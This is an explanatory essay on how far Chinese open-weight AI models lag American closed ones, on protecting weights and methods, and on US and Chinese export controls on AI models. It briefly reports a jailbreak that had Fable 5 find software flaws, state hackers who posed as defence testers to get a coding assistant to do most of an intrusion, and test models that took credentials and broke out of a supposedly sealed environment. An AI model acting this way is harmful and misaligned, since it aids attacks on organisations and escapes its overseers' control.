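The choice of test explains much of the spread. On a set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and the best American model 100, so the test no longer distinguishes them. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74, while three American models scored between 81 and 90. On CAISI's private programming test, whose problems no developer can have trained on, the two Chinese models scored 42 and 44 per cent and the American ones between 61 and 80. *How far behind are open models* compares public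 and private tests more widely and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The newsletter Interconnects also points out that CAISI and Epoch AI both test programming with a bare set of tools and a fixed budget. Developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate programs, so the results may not reflect what customers get.

Each figure is also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. That score would put it at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. A difference of a month or two between evaluators therefore means little. Epoch AI thought the gap had widened slightly by May,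 while AISI thought it had narrowed by July, and both could be right about their own tests.

People also use "lag" for both the time taken to match an older model and the time needed to match the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60, and nobody can know how long matching that score will take until it happens. Two American models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would follow.

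Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of an early joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI, which came out on 23 July. The evaluators gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, with any of them, while the best closed models did so with about twenty. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators did not convert these results into a lag in months. They had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not get the same help, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The gap is therefore smaller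 for a criminal than the scores suggest.

A lead of months is useful mainly as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders have limited time, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox browser fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users.

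A rival that obtained a closed model's weights on the day of release could be running the model within weeks. By these measurements, Chinese developers without the weights take about four to seven months to match it, even with help from distillation and published research. Keeping the weights secret therefore probably accounts for most of the lead, though the developers' shortage of chips presumably causes part of the delay.

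### Should companies guard the methods first?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the companies were not protecting anything properly and should start by protecting their methods. OpenAI had dismissed him that April over an alleged leak. He said a memo he wrote to the board about weak security was part of the reason, which the company denied. In June he published Situational Awareness, a series of essays about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

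He estimated that methods improve enough each year for developers to get the same result with about a third of the computing power. A company that missed three years of such improvements would need about thirty times as many chips to keep up. He guessed that American chip controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, so on his figures a leak of one year's improvements would cancel out that increase. He also thought the methods needed protection sooner than the weights, because the methods for AGI were already being developed and its weights would not exist for some years.

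Aschenbrenner believed the secrets could be kept. He argued that only dozens of people at each company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and that trading firms keep secrets an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and built their reactor programme around heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb. Some historians doubt it, because German army scientists apparently learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement and rejected purer graphite as too expensive.

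He predicted that within 12 to 24 months the American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party, a forecast that can now be checked. If they did not, he expected a few American companies to pull far ahead of everyone else, including the open-weight models.

Those 24 months ended in June 2026, and Chinese developers had not fallen far behind. According to Interconnects, the gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a gap that short implies that the secrets leaked. But nobody has published evidence that Chinese spies stole a major training method during those 24 months. Ding copied his files before the essays appeared, and the files concerned hardware and the software that runs it.

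R1 suggests another explanation. Aschenbrenner had expected the next advance to come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers instead of training it only to imitate text. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent product of this kind, in September 2024, but described the method only in outline and hid the model's detailed reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later, and in January 2025 it released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, while DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying o1's reasoning. Even if OpenAI was right, distilling a model is not stealing the method used to train it, and other laboratories soon got similar results using the method DeepSeek published.

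Here the view that rivals rediscover methods within months looks better than Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, much as the first helium-neon laser had, and good researchers who knew the earlier literature could guess the rest. In the model's terms, T_own for the method was about four months, so perfect secrecy could not have added more than that to the lead. The argument is weaker for the small improvements that make training cheaper, since customers cannot see those in the finished product. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. A rival might not find such a trick for years, or even know that it was missing one.

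Secrecy would also slow the companies down. Aschenbrenner accepts this and argues that working at 90 per cent speed with a lead is better than working at full speed and giving everything away. A company that slows by 10 per cent loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If the rival does its own research, a lead of four to seven months would disappear in about three to six years, unless the secrecy slowed the rival too. If the rival mostly copies, it slows down along with the leader and the lead shrinks much more slowly. The value of his proposal therefore depends on how much of China's progress is copying, and the experts who talked to Reuters disagree about that.

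### How well the laboratories protect themselves

Aschenbrenner described security at the American AI companies in 2024 as little better than an ordinary start-up's. His best evidence was Google DeepMind's own safety framework, which rated security from 0 to 4. On his reading, a company needed level 3 to stop a country like North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. DeepMind rated itself at level 0, though he thought it probably had the best security of the American companies. Ding had evaded Google's controls for a year by copying text into a note-taking program and saving it as PDFs.

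In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw employees' discussions of how the company's technology worked. According to press accounts, he did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the breach would have exposed methods but not model weights.

The companies say they have improved their security since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred new security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit is effective because the files are so large. At a megabyte a second, a 2.8-terabyte model would take 32 days to copy, which gives the company time to notice. But Anthropic designed the measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop a determined effort by a leading intelligence service.

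The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think no company can defend systems connected to the internet against such a service using commercial security products. Aschenbrenner quotes a security specialist who made a similar judgement about weights, and he concludes that only a government-run project could bring the risk of theft down to a few per cent. He wants isolated data centres with military guards, security clearances for researchers, and approval from several people before anyone runs code. The Cipher Brief proposes milder measures, with the government sharing intelligence about hackers with the companies and publishing guidance on protecting unreleased models.

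In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was cut off from the outside. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than models "going rogue". The accident shows that one of the richest AI companies could be wrong about whether its own system was sealed. That doesn't mean a spy could have taken OpenAI's weights, which were stored elsewhere.

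Better isolation would protect weights more than methods. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded machines and limit how quickly anyone copies them, but a researcher who takes a job in Beijing can remember a method that fits in a few lines of code.

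## Restricting who may use an AI model

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights on guarded machines, millions of people may use the model over the internet. Limiting who can use it is a form of denial rather than secrecy. The American government first tried to control the weights, and by June 2026 it was trying to restrict who could use the models.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the debate was about chips, but the framework was also the first American rule to control exports of model weights. Exporting a closed model's weights would require a licence if the developer had used more than 10^26 calculations to train it, which is about three months' work for 25,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips running at half speed. According to National Law Review, officials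 would normally refuse a licence outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on American chips.

Officials wanted to keep the best models from people who would use them for chemical or biological weapons, hacking or mass surveillance, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. They exempted open-weight models, because a licence requirement has little effect on a file that anybody can download. The rule did not affect ordinary customers either. A bank in Paris, for example, could still send questions to a model in Virginia, because the weights stayed in the United States.

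The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, but BIS, the export control office, only issued a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations, although Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as having ended with the announcement. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that BIS should have submitted even that announcement to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the framework only in the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Until then it could have resumed enforcing the controls on weights without notice, but when it decided to act against two particular models, it sent a letter instead.

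### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5, a more specialised one. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

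The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. BIS doesn't have to publish such letters or ask for comments first. It had used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China. The new letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the two models. Lawyers said that the government had never enforced export controls against the use of a running model. It had not generally counted a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export.

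Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign. An online account usually shows an e-mail address, a payment card and a rough location, but not citizenship, and a French engineer working in Chicago counted as foreign too. So Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Companies that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways of checking users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

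The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen it find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, cite reports that the jailbreak let users find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the government has published neither the letter nor its evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down.

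On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5 in July, according to National Law Review. In October the Associated Press reported that the US government had lifted the restrictions, without distinguishing between the two models (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). For Mythos 5, this may mean only that foreigners no longer need a licence, since the model was never offered to the general public.

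### Releases that developers limit themselves

Developers have also limited releases by choice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then published larger versions in stages until November. In August, six months after the announcement, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own equivalent of the full version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

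Modern restrictions tend to apply to particular abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI has also reportedly given the government the right to approve or reject some customers, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for reviewing the most capable models before release.

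### What access limits can and cannot do

An approved list makes distillation harder because it is difficult to open fake accounts when every customer is an institution whose staff the developer has met. But the list protects only the model it covers. Other developers can still try to distil Fable 5, which is not covered, and learn what they can from its outputs.

Access limits can also slow down criminals and spies, since the developer can watch what its customers do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding assistant against about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model that it was testing defences, and it did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic is the only source for most of this. The company could see the hackers at work, but they had used ordinary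 commercial accounts, so a rule against Chinese customers would probably not have kept them out.

Defenders gain time if they get the model first. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Google says this discovery allowed the flaw to be fixed before anyone exploited it. Early access helps most when everyone with systems to protect has it. As a result of the letter of 12 June, defenders in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 along with attackers, so they gained no time.

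Limiting access to a model cannot stop a rival from training its own, or recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Commerce Department was able to get Fable 5 switched off in an evening because Anthropic ran every copy. Four days later, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, and no letter could have withdrawn them. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed it on a major coding leaderboard, according to National Law Review. Moonshot promised to publish the weights within eleven days.

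### Allies and the off switch

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI over lunch that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. His concern for the companies was reasonable, because customers had an alternative. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. But the letter did not cause this. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already grown nearly tenfold or more since January 2025, and OpenRouter's users switch models easily, often to save money. Nobody has published a count of customers who left because of the letter.

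Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, develop Macron's worry into an argument about what they call dependent states, meaning every country except the United States and China. They argue that attackers already use capable AI and that defenders increasingly need it too. The best models come from those two countries, and either can cut off foreign users. Attackers will still get models nearly as good, by downloading them or by lying about who they are. A dependent state could therefore face AI-assisted attacks without the AI it needs to resist them.

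A country denied access to a model could build its own, but the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Matching an older model gets cheaper as training methods improve, so a determined country can always afford to match last year's model, but its attackers may be using a newer one.

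National projects often depend on the two leaders anyway. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government buy from at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and keep a downloaded model on its own machines as a reserve. They say it should practise switching to the reserve and negotiate guarantees of access, as countries do for energy. They estimate that the computers for the reserve would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These are necessary because a downloaded model can need a lot of hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that for a poor country, spending on ordinary security, such as installing updates and managing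 passwords, almost certainly buys more protection than training a model.

They compare such restrictions to those on satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. The comparison may understate the problem for American AI companies. Europeans who distrusted GPS had to wait until 2016 for Galileo, the European system, to begin service, but a company that distrusts Anthropic can download a Chinese model the same day.

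Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they generalise from one episode, which is the weak point of their argument. The episode lasted nineteen days, and foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors, so the immediate loss was small. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. The US government could also send the same letter to every company that supplies those substitutes.

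### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones. The prohibited AI technologies include software that writes and disguises malicious code to attack critical systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. The restricted technologies include some chip designs, techniques for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, and the core technology of the most powerful models, such as their weights and source code.

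Under the draft, a model counts as powerful if its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The first threshold is the same as in the American rule of 2025. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, and the largest had used about a fifth as many calculations. Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights. Developers could stay just below that threshold by choosing a smaller design, though Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion weights. The top-ten test is the vaguest, since rankings disagree and the draft does not specify which ones count.

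China would treat foreign users quite differently from how the Commerce Department did in June. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), foreigners could use a restricted model through an app or online service without a licence, but installing it in a data centre abroad would require one.

| | American rule on weights | Letter to Anthropic | Chinese draft |
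|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | Closed, above 10^26 calculations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Above 10^26 calculations or 2 trillion weights, or in the top ten |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign use over the internet | Free | Licence | Free |
| Open-weight release | Exempt | Not relevant | Automatic licence |
| Outcome | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026 | Still a draft on 20 November 2026 |

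The commerce ministry says that the controls would keep dangerous tools from non-state actors and that it wants to encourage open-source AI. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and companies that want to publish new weights would get a licence automatically after registering (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). If the ministry keeps to this, foreigners will lose little. But the government could later stop granting licences automatically, so companies abroad that build on Chinese models, in India for example, cannot be sure of getting future versions. According to ChinaTalk, developers also have a reason to publish large models quickly, before the final rules arrive.

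Some analysts see bargaining power as another motive. ChinaTalk notes that the catalogue has recently listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

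The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November and had not settled its final scope when Akin described it on 20 November. But one part took effect on 16 October. Chinese companies must now register before they sell or license any listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way on that date. Chinese officials reversed Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, after a security review. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence. ChinaTalk found no similar registration duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

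### Openness or restriction

Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in July, argued that the United States should answer Chinese restrictions by spreading its own AI as widely as possible. If Washington refuses to sell AI to foreign customers, they will buy it from someone else. Export restrictions can work for a while, he grants, but the suppliers that emerge in the meantime tend to stay in business. The problem is worse with AI because a model with more users gives its developer more data and attracts more software built around it. He would still deny advanced abilities to rival governments and restrict abilities with clear military uses. Jamison expected Beijing to hoard its best models. The October draft only partly matches this prediction, since foreigners could still use those models online and developers could still publish them.

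Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes a related case for open weights. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a leading model and cannot afford to depend on expensive closed ones, so they will adapt open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over a year. If Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, these users would build on Chinese models and the United States would lose influence over technical standards. On this view, export controls can delay a competitor but cannot determine who leads.

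The best argument for restriction is that publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that limits access can relax the limit a month later, as happened with Fable 5, but one that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot recall them. The danger is also growing quickly, so even a delay of a few months is worth having. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, for about £65 an attempt.

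Supporters of restriction can also reply to Jamison that customers can only move to a rival that offers the same thing. Customers who want help with letters or accounts can easily switch to a Chinese model, so cutting them off achieves little and costs a lot. Someone who wants a model that can break into a browser has no equally good substitute yet, to judge by Kimi K3's results in the July tests. This favours narrow limits on dangerous abilities over a ban on foreigners using the whole model, and Jamison's exception for military uses supports the same conclusion. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and open legal process.

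People disagree more sharply about open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is fragile. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials that week. All of these companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free models.

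The Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups and their investors, proposed a compromise that July. It observed that few users own enough chips to run the largest open models, so most will rent chips from cloud companies, which can check customers and watch for abuse. These checks would catch many ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can run the models on its own machines.
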